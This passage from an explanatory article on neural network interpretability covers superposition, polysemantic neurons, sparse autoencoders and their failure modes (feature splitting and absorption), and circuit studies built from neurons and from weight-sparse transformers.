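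The amount of packing can also depend on how researchers train the network. In the toy models of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), changing the weight decay, a penalty on large weights, changes the degree of superposition. Common features also tend to be better represented than rare ones in these models.

Features that occur together are poor candidates for sharing a neuron. In Elhage and colleagues' networks, such features tended to lie at right angles, or, if there was no room for that, to lie side by side or merge into one. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions. This fits the case of units that respond to both cars and dogs, although the two do sometimes appear together.

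The combination of features that share a neuron may not be random. Two networks trained on similar data could combine the same unrelated features in one neuron, so a neuron that recurs in several models, like those Gurnee and colleagues found in GPT-2, doesn't necessarily have a single meaning.

### From directions to neurons

In the toy model so far, the coordinates of h need not mean anything individually, like those of a transformer's residual stream. Elhage and colleagues then applied a ReLU to h as well, which makes each coordinate a neuron in the usual sense. With ten features of decreasing importance and five neurons, the best networks had these arrangements:

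| How often each feature is present | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| 50% or more | Each neuron has one feature |
| 20–50% | Three neurons have one feature each, and two neurons share three features |
| 5–8% | All five neurons are polysemantic and together store eight features |
| 4% or less | Each feature corresponds to a pair of neurons |

Five neurons form ten pairs, so in the last arrangement every feature can have its own pair, and each neuron then helps represent four features. The theory thus predicts neurons that represent one feature, polysemantic neurons that represent several, and networks that contain both.

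Elhage and colleagues selected these results by training 1,000 networks for each level of sparsity and showing the one with the lowest loss, although they say typical networks were often similar. The hidden ReLU also did not help with the task, and larger networks learned to bypass it. They then trained small networks to compute the absolute value of each feature, which requires the ReLU. These networks could also handle more features than they had room to process separately. But Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of their findings apply to real networks.

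### Packing and abstraction

A unit can respond to different-looking things without being polysemantic. InceptionV1's dog-head units, for example, respond to heads facing left and heads facing right, which are two cases of the same thing. Olah and colleagues call any unit that responds to several cases "multifaceted" and use "polysemantic" only for those whose cases are unrelated.

If a dog-head unit outputs 0.8 for heads facing either direction, a later dog detector can give it a single positive weight, because the direction doesn't matter for detecting a dog. But if 4e:55 outputs 0.8 for both a cat and a car, no single weight is right for a later cat detector, which needs input from other units to distinguish them.

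The layer therefore keeps most of the information that packing removes from a single neuron. In the three-feature example, features 2 and 3 both set the first neuron to −0.5, but they set the second to 0.87 and −0.87, so the two neurons together distinguish them.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count a neuron as polysemantic only if it is strongly active for two distinct concepts and changing its activation affects the model's behaviour in relation to both. In Freiesleben's terms, the neuron must meet both the coactivation and the functional role conditions for each concept. The evidence Olah and colleagues give for neuron 4e:55 mainly concerns what activates it.

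### Several meanings without a shortage of units

A neuron can also have several meanings when features do not outnumber neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes one cause of such polysemantic neurons, which is that the features don't line up with the neurons. Each neuron then responds to several features, as with the rotated tree and bed units, even though the features' directions don't overlap.

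This explanation fits the residual stream, where the axes have no special role. It is less convincing for layers that apply a nonlinearity to each unit, because Bau and colleagues' rotation test suggests that training aligns many features with individual units in those layers.

Another possible cause is chance. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) showed that polysemantic neurons can form even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. A network starts training with random weights, so each feature begins slightly closer to some neurons than to others. Regularization that favours few active neurons can strengthen this early advantage until the feature depends mostly on one neuron. If two features start closest to the same neuron, both may come to depend on it.

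Features often start closest to the same neuron by chance. If 100 features each started closest to a randomly chosen one of 100 neurons, about 63 of them would share a neuron with at least one other feature. With 1,000 neurons, about nine would. Training determines whether features keep sharing a neuron. If two features often occurred together, the errors caused by sharing might push them onto different neurons, so this explanation probably also works best for features that rarely occur together.

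The causes can operate together, but they have different practical consequences. If a network packs several features into one neuron because it lacks room, forcing each neuron to have one meaning should make the network drop features and perform worse. If the features share a neuron by chance, a different starting point or regularizer might separate them with little loss in performance. Lecomte and colleagues call for measuring this trade-off, which would show how much polysemanticity is avoidable.

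### Evidence from trained networks

Polysemantic neurons are easy to find in trained networks, but finding them doesn't show what causes them. Shi and colleagues note that a list of neurons' meanings doesn't establish how many features a layer holds or whether their directions overlap. Barez and colleagues treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Sparse autoencoders find many more directions than a layer has units, but related methods can find meaningful directions even without superposition.

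Some reports of polysemanticity are also weak. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) selected the 30% of GPT-2's neurons that were most active for each class in a dataset. For positive and negative IMDB film reviews, more than 60% of the selected neurons were the same. The study treats this overlap as a high degree of polysemanticity, but both classes are English film reviews, so a neuron that responds only to writing about films would appear in both selections. Other neurons may seem to have several meanings because they respond to one spelling, as Ait Hou and Hwa found.

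The word-pair neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found are better evidence, because a few of them together can identify a pair that none of them detects reliably alone. Each pair is also rare and no two pairs coincide, which are the conditions under which the toy model favours packing. The language of a passage matters more to the model's predictions than any single pair, and some models have a neuron nearly dedicated to French. These cases fit the theory well, but it did not predict them in advance.

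### Splitting a unit into its concepts

Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *MonoQPM*, studied polysemanticity in QPM, a classifier with an unusually simple last layer. Each class has up to five features from a small shared set, and the class's score is the sum of their activations. No class can subtract a feature to correct for another feature's second meaning. Norrenbrock and colleagues argue that this design rules out superposition in the final features, so any polysemanticity there must have another cause.

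On ImageNet, each feature helps recognise about 100 of the 1,000 classes, and training pushes it to be active whenever one of those classes is the right answer. The 100 classes are unlikely to all share a single concept, and learning to recognise each class separately is difficult. It is easier for the feature to respond to a few concepts, each of which covers some of the classes.

MonoQPM splits each feature of a finished QPM in four steps:

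1. It collects correctly classified training images from the classes that use the feature.
2. For each image, it records how much of each channel in the earlier layers is active, ignoring the strength of the activation.
3. It compresses this record into one number, chosen to separate the classes well.
4. It groups the images by this number, lets a statistical criterion determine how many groups there are, and treats each group as a concept.

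In a ResNet-50, this produced an average of 2.4 concepts per feature for car models, 2.6 for bird species and 4.9 for ImageNet.

To check the splits, Norrenbrock and colleagues trained QPMs on a mixture of 200 bird species and 196 car models. Many features served both birds and cars, which have almost nothing in common except colour. MonoQPM separated the birds from the cars in these features with 100% accuracy, without labels for which collection each image came from. The result shows that a final feature can merge things that the network had kept apart, as 4e:55 does. However, this was an easy test of the method, because MonoQPM had labels for the individual species and models, and birds and cars look so different that the earlier layers were almost certain to distinguish them.

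A second test measured whether the splits improve predictions. A feature that responds to both birds and cars raises the scores of its car classes even when the image shows a bird. MonoQPM avoids this by raising only the scores of classes that share the concept it identifies in the image. Norrenbrock and colleagues had both models output sets of classes large enough to include the correct one at a chosen rate. On ImageNet, MonoQPM's sets included the correct class 88% of the time and were 66% as large as QPM's.

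MonoQPM's improvement doesn't prove that it found the concepts the network uses. It uses the highest-scoring class to determine which concept is present, so the improvement could come partly from lowering the scores of classes unlike that one. A simple baseline that split each feature's classes into two groups by similarity achieved much of the same improvement. On a measure of how plausible wrong classes remain, where lower is better, QPM scored 20.5 on ImageNet, the baseline 17.0 and MonoQPM 16.5.

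The study tests the theory of superposition only indirectly. Its closest link to the theory is that features generally had more concepts when they had to serve more classes, as one would expect if a shortage of features leads to sharing. But Norrenbrock and colleagues did not vary how often concepts occur together, which determines whether packing is useful in the toy model.

It is also debatable whether QPM excludes superposition. Shi and colleagues define superposition as overlapping directions that a decoder can still read, and QPM represents 1,000 classes as overlapping sets of up to five features. This closely resembles the toy network in which each feature was a pair of neurons. By that definition, QPM's final features would be polysemantic because the classes themselves are in superposition.

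## Alternatives to the neuron as the unit of analysis

If a layer stores its features as overlapping directions, most features have no neuron of their own, so a researcher who wants one meaning per unit has to find the directions instead. Since 2023 the usual tool for this has been the sparse autoencoder. Its early results made neurons look like a poor unit of analysis, but newer work suggests that some concepts need a whole region rather than a single direction, and that circuits built from neurons can be as compact as those built from directions.

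### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, rewrites a layer's activations x as a sum of learned directions:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F

Here each dᵢ is a direction, b is a constant, and F is usually much larger than the number of units in the layer. The number fᵢ is the activation of feature i, which the autoencoder computes as an ordinary neuron would:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

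Training adjusts the directions, the weights wᵢ and the biases cᵢ to minimise the average of

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, with λ setting the strength of the penalty. Because there are more directions than units, many combinations of features can add up to the same x, and the penalty favours those that use few features at a time. The directions have a fixed length of 1 because otherwise the autoencoder could halve the penalty by doubling every direction and halving every fᵢ, without making the code any sparser.

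The penalty also makes activations too small. If x contains a single feature of strength v, the loss is (v − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = v − λ/2. With v = 3 and λ = 1, the activation is 2.5 instead of 3. Barez and colleagues describe variants that avoid this shrinkage. A top-k autoencoder, for example, keeps the k largest activations for each input, with k commonly between 32 and 150, and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty.

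An SAE learns from activations alone, without labels or information about how a direction affects the network's output, so researchers have to test separately whether a feature has a functional role.

### From 512 neurons to 4,096 features

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied the method to a one-layer transformer whose MLP has 512 neurons. One of these neurons responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The team trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion recorded activations, and studied one with 4,096 features closely. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, independently took the same approach.

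Some of the 4,096 features respond to things that no neuron clearly represents. One responds to DNA sequences, but DNA makes up only a tiny part of what activates the most similar neuron. Another responds to Hebrew, and the team found no neuron whose top examples included Hebrew.

To compare features with neurons more generally, one of the researchers, Adam Jermyn, scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The score reflected how confident he was in his interpretation of each unit, how specific the interpretation was, and how well it fitted the unit's activations and its effect on the next token. Jermyn saw examples from the whole range of activations because many neurons seem to have one meaning when only the strongest are considered. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, which means he could not even form a hypothesis about the typical neuron.

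Features also did better than neurons in automated tests. A language model had to judge from a unit's written label whether the unit would promote a given token. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

The human comparison relies on one person's judgement, and neurons may score especially poorly in a one-layer model. Gurnee and colleagues found that larger models use fewer neurons per feature on average, so neurons might score better in a similar test on a larger model.

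Autoencoders might also find patterns that come from the text rather than from anything the model learned. To check this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the model's weights and trained another autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations. It found many features for single tokens, but the team could make little sense of the rest. In the original model, removing a feature lowered the probability of tokens that fit it, and holding one at a high value made the model write matching text.

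The features still left out part of what the layer does. Replacing the MLP's activations with the reconstruction from 4,096 features raised the loss by 21% of the increase that removing the MLP would cause. With 131,072 features and a weaker penalty, the figure fell to 5.5%.

Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, reports in a comment published with Bricken and colleagues' paper that he replicated its main results on another one-layer model. He also measured how many neurons each feature's direction involves. Of the features, 4% corresponded well to a single neuron, another 4% corresponded well to a combination of two to ten neurons, and the remaining 92% were spread over many neurons.

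### Features in a production model

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, moved from this small model to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic then offered to the public. They trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through the model. This took less compute than training them on an MLP layer would have.

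The best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, both in photographs and in text in different languages, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 of the feature's activations. Opus rated the strongest ones highly consistent with the label, while weaker ones included other bridges and tourist attractions. The researchers chose this feature and three others because they had simple interpretations, so the ratings don't describe a typical feature.

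Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The remaining 12 million or so are still an incomplete list, because rarer concepts get their own features only in larger autoencoders. Templeton and colleagues also say they have no rigorous way to check whether the features faithfully capture what the model computes.

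### When one feature becomes many

The number of features in an autoencoder also affects what the features mean. In Bricken and colleagues' model, an autoencoder with 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing any data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The one with 4,096 features had three for base64, and one with 16,384 had many more, a pattern called feature splitting.

Of the three base64 features, one responds mainly to letters, one to digits, and one to strings that encode ordinary text. Distinguishing letters from digits helps the model predict the next token. Its tokenizer would have joined two neighbouring digits into one token, so the token after a single digit is probably not a digit. The digit feature therefore gives less support to digits as the next token.

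Other splits are harder to accept as separate concepts. One of the larger autoencoders had over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts, such as mathematical writing. The penalty on activity may be partly responsible, since one feature for "the in physics" incurs a smaller penalty than a feature for "the" plus a feature for physics. But Bricken and colleagues think the model itself may combine the two, because this would let it predict the nouns that follow "the" in a physics text more precisely than it could by adding two general predictions.

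Anthropic compares the number of features to a knob that sets the resolution, with more features giving a finer view. The features do not form a strict hierarchy, because they merge as well as split from one size of autoencoder to the next. Splitting also does not always produce more meaningful features. Barez and colleagues give the example of a "bank" feature, which might split into one feature for investment banks and another for river banks, or into several that each respond to the word in any sense.

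### When a general feature falls silent

In feature absorption, a general feature stays in the dictionary but is inactive in some cases where it should be active, because a more specific feature has taken over part of its direction. In the example from the survey by Barez and colleagues, a feature for words that start with S may be inactive on "short", where a feature for that word is active instead.

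The loss explains why this happens. Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for whatever else is distinctive about "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. Most S words then produce the activation p, while "short" produces p + c. Two dictionaries reconstruct both cases perfectly:

| Directions in the dictionary | Active on other S words | Active on "short" | Total activity on "short" |
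|---|---|---|---|
| p and c | p at 1 | p at 1, c at 1 | 2 |
| p and (p + c)/√2 | p at 1 | (p + c)/√2 at 1.41 | 1.41 |

The dictionary in the lower row has the smaller penalty, so training favors it, even though its "starts with S" feature no longer activates on "short". Every word that does activate the feature still starts with S, so its top examples don't reveal the gap. Researchers can find such gaps by training a probe for the same property and looking for words that activate the probe but not the feature.

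Absorption makes it hard to read a hierarchy of concepts from an SAE. In a proper hierarchy, a feature for dogs would be active whenever a feature for poodles is. An absorbed dog feature might be inactive on poodles, so its inactivity would not show that no dog is present.

The features also vary between runs. According to a survey by Barez and colleagues, autoencoders that differ only in their random starting weights often share fewer than half their features. Common and clear features tend to recur, while rare ones vary more. Barez and colleagues recommend treating an SAE's features as one valid approximation rather than as the true features.

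### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, are a variant designed to reduce absorption. They put the features in a fixed order and require the early ones to reconstruct the activations without help from the rest. If x̂(m) is the reconstruction from the first m features, the loss becomes

loss = Σ_m ‖x − x̂(m)‖² + penalty

where the sum covers a few chosen sizes, such as the first 1,000 features, the first 4,000 and all 16,000. The small early group does best with general features, and the later ones can add detail.

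In the example with "short", suppose that "starts with S" belongs to the early group and the specific feature does not. If the general feature is active on "short", the early reconstruction is p and its squared error is 1. If the general feature is inactive, the early reconstruction is zero and the error is 2. Absorption still reduces the penalty by 0.59λ, but it now adds 1 to the reconstruction error, so it lowers the total loss only if λ is above about 1.7.

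Nesting helps keep general features active, but the researcher chooses the number and size of the groups, so the levels are partly a product of the method. A strict order from general to specific also fits poorly with features that merge as well as split.

### Regions instead of directions

If features keep splitting as the dictionary grows, some concepts may not be single directions. Bricken and colleagues suggested in 2023 that features might have more than one dimension, in which case larger dictionaries would keep dividing the same region more finely. The curve manifold in InceptionV1 is a possible example of a multidimensional feature.

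Fel and colleagues built their block-sparse featurizers for such cases. The reconstruction is a sum over a few active blocks g:

x̂ = Σ_g z_g D_g

where D_g holds the block's directions and z_g is a short list of coordinates. The length of z_g indicates how strongly the concept is present, and its position within the block indicates which version of the concept it is. In the image model DINOv3, for example, one block covers a range from cabbage leaves to cauliflower florets, and images computed for points along the way change smoothly from one to the other.

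A block with more dimensions always reconstructs activations at least as well, so reconstruction error can't show whether blocks are better than directions. Fel and colleagues instead counted the bits needed to describe an activation to a fixed accuracy:

L = log₂ C(G, k) + L(coordinates) + L(remaining error) + L(dictionary)/N

C(G, k) is the number of ways to choose k active blocks from G, and N is the number of activations over which the dictionary's description length is spread. The first term is the largest, and grouping directions into blocks reduces it. Choosing 30 of 3,000 separate directions takes about 239 bits, while choosing 10 of 1,000 blocks with three directions each takes about 78. But each block switches its three directions on together, so blocks give a shorter description overall only if those directions tend to be active together.

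In DINOv3, describing the model's activations to within a 20% error took fewer bits with blocks of directions than with single directions, at every dictionary size and sparsity level tested. With that much error, the activations still work almost as well for classifying images and outlining objects. The description was shortest with two to four dimensions per block.

The researchers also measured how many dimensions the blocks use. The stable rank of a block is the total variation in its coordinates divided by the variation along its main direction. If the variation along three directions is 4, 4 and 2, the stable rank is 10/4 = 2.5. Even when each block had 16 dimensions, the average stable rank levelled off at around three.

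Fel and colleagues tested whether the method can recover known regions by adding together points from circles, spheres and other shapes, then asking each method to separate them. Blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each shape, compared with about 53% for an ordinary SAE. This invented data had exactly the structure that the blocks assume, so the test shows that the method works when that assumption is true, but it doesn't show whether real networks have that structure.

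The estimate of two to four dimensions is an average from a single image model. Language models may differ, and some concepts may well need only one direction. Even if the blocks give a short description of the activations, later layers may not use them.

### Circuits built from neurons

All these methods replace neurons with units learned from data, and the replacement is never exact. An SAE leaves out part of each activation, and its features depend on its size and how its weights are initialized. Arora and colleagues therefore asked how much researchers gain by giving up neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, they compared subject-verb agreement circuits built from neurons with circuits built from the features of publicly available SAEs.

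To test a circuit, they set everything outside it to its average activation and measured m, the difference between the model's scores for the correct and incorrect verb forms:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

where m(nothing) is the difference when the circuit, too, is set to its average. If the full model's difference is 4, and it falls to 3.8 with only the circuit and to 0 with nothing, the faithfulness is 0.95. A good circuit should also be complete, which means that the preference disappears when they remove the circuit and keep everything else.

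Neurons did poorly in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons used the MLP layer's output, W_out h, instead of the neurons' activations, h. Only the activations form a privileged basis, which means that their coordinates have a special role in the network's design. They have this role because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. W_out spreads the effect of a single active neuron over many output coordinates, so a circuit that involves one neuron can seem to involve thousands of units. Using the activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

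This closed most of the gap with SAEs, and a better way of choosing neurons closed the rest. Testing every neuron in turn would take too long, so researchers estimate each one's effect from gradients. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over many steps between two inputs. It is slow and often inaccurate in deep networks. Arora and colleagues instead used RelP, which treats each nonlinearity as a fixed multiplier for a given input.

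The nonlinearity in Llama's MLP layers shows why this helps. It turns a number x into x · σ(x), where σ(x) lies between 0 and 1. At x = 2, σ(x) is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. Lowering x to zero therefore reduces the output by 1.76. The ordinary gradient at x = 2 is 1.09, which gives an estimated reduction of 2 · 1.09 = 2.18. Holding σ(x) at 0.88 gives the correct reduction, 2 · 0.88 = 1.76. RelP also needs only one backward pass, while integrated gradients needed ten. The team used these approximations only to choose neurons and tested the resulting circuits in the original model.

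With both changes, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and the neuron circuits were as small as those built from SAE features. A neuron that appears in the circuit at two positions in the sentence is counted twice. Even so, 200 is a tiny fraction of the possible total, because the model has over 450,000 MLP neurons and each could count once per token.

The connections were less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%. A diagram of that many connections is too large for a person to read, unlike a list of 200 neurons.

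### Steering from Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also repeated the experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues had found an internal step for Texas between Dallas and Austin. Lindsey's team had used cross-layer transcoders, which are related to SAEs and learn to predict the output of MLP layers from their input. Arora and colleagues used only neurons and studied a different model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

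For the question about Dallas, their method selected 257 neurons. From these they picked 23 with particularly meaningful labels and sorted them into six groups, "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". To test a group, they multiplied its activations by a constant and looked at the model's most likely answer. For five of the six groups, the answer changed in the expected way. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capital of another state. Changing the "state" group did not change the most likely answer.

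Changing the activation of a single neuron in the "say a capital" group made the model answer with the state instead of its capital on a majority of 50 such questions. This is good evidence that the neuron helps turn a state into its capital, and the neuron satisfies the functional role condition more clearly than most single neurons in language models.

But the neurons in a sparse circuit don't each need to have one meaning. One neuron in the "Dallas" group is labeled as responding primarily to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". The 23 neurons also make up less than a tenth of the circuit and were chosen because their labels made sense. From a circuit for one task, we can learn only what its neurons do in that task. In a test with cats but no cars, the InceptionV1 unit that responds to both would seem to detect only cats.

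The results of Bricken and Arora are compatible, because the typical neuron can be hard to interpret on its own even if a small set of neurons is enough to control one behaviour. Arora and colleagues conclude that new dictionary methods should always report a comparison with MLP neurons, which recent work on circuits had usually left out. They also suggest that newer MLP designs may have made neurons sparser, but they did not test this.

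### Networks trained to have cleaner neurons

Researchers can try to train networks whose neurons are easier to interpret, instead of looking for a better unit in a finished network. Bricken and colleagues first tried this by allowing only a very few neurons to be active at once, but the neurons still had several meanings.

Suppose four equally common features, A to D, each predict a different next token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token with certainty but otherwise splits its probability equally among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ · ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always splits its probability equally between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favors the neuron with two meanings, even though there is only one neuron and no directions overlap.

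Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI restricted the connections instead in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After every training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, and in their sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 remained. Each neuron then has only a few input and output connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons. They also kept about three quarters of the activations at zero.

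The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the team searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with the rest of the model held at its average values. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in an ordinary model with the same overall loss.

In one task, the model has to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes (neurons and other single channels) and 9 connections:

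1. A neuron in the first MLP layer is active for both single and double quotation marks, so it detects where the text began.
2. Another neuron contributes a signal that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
3. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far. Two brackets among 40 tokens give the same average as one among 20, so this account predicts that the model will confuse a long nested list with a flat one. The complete model did fail on long lists in this way, and predicting such an unexpected error is stronger evidence for the account than reproducing correct answers.

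Gao and colleagues chose three circuits to study by hand because the circuits seemed simple, and each took a researcher about a day. When they checked the nodes on ordinary code instead of the test tasks, some had exactly one meaning but others did not. Sparse weights therefore reduce the problem that Bricken and colleagues found, but do not eliminate it.

Removing more weights from a model of a given size gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the team has not been able to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The team calls sparse models extremely inefficient to train and run, and expects that these models will probably never match the most capable ones. As a partial workaround, it trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with learned translations between their activations, but the results are preliminary.

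Barez and colleagues describe a 2026 method that trains a language model together with an SAE and keeps the SAE's directions at right angles to each other. This gives each activation only one possible decomposition, which an ordinary SAE can't guarantee.

Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) dropped the sparsity penalty in *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm*. They trained a three-layer network on CLIP's representations of images, with a separate group of neurons for each of about 300 broad ImageNet categories. Each layer learned, without error signals from later layers, to respond strongly to pairs of images from the same category and weakly to pairs from different ones.

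In their examples, a first-layer neuron responds to eggnog, a second-layer neuron to chains, padlocks and necklaces, and a third-layer neuron to water in the background. Two language models judged that a neuron's label fitted about 83% of its top images, but the researchers had selected the 430 neurons they tested because those images resembled one another. They support the claim that later layers are more abstract with examples rather than a measurement. The neurons belong to the added network, so they provide a new way to describe CLIP's representations but do not make CLIP's own neurons more selective.
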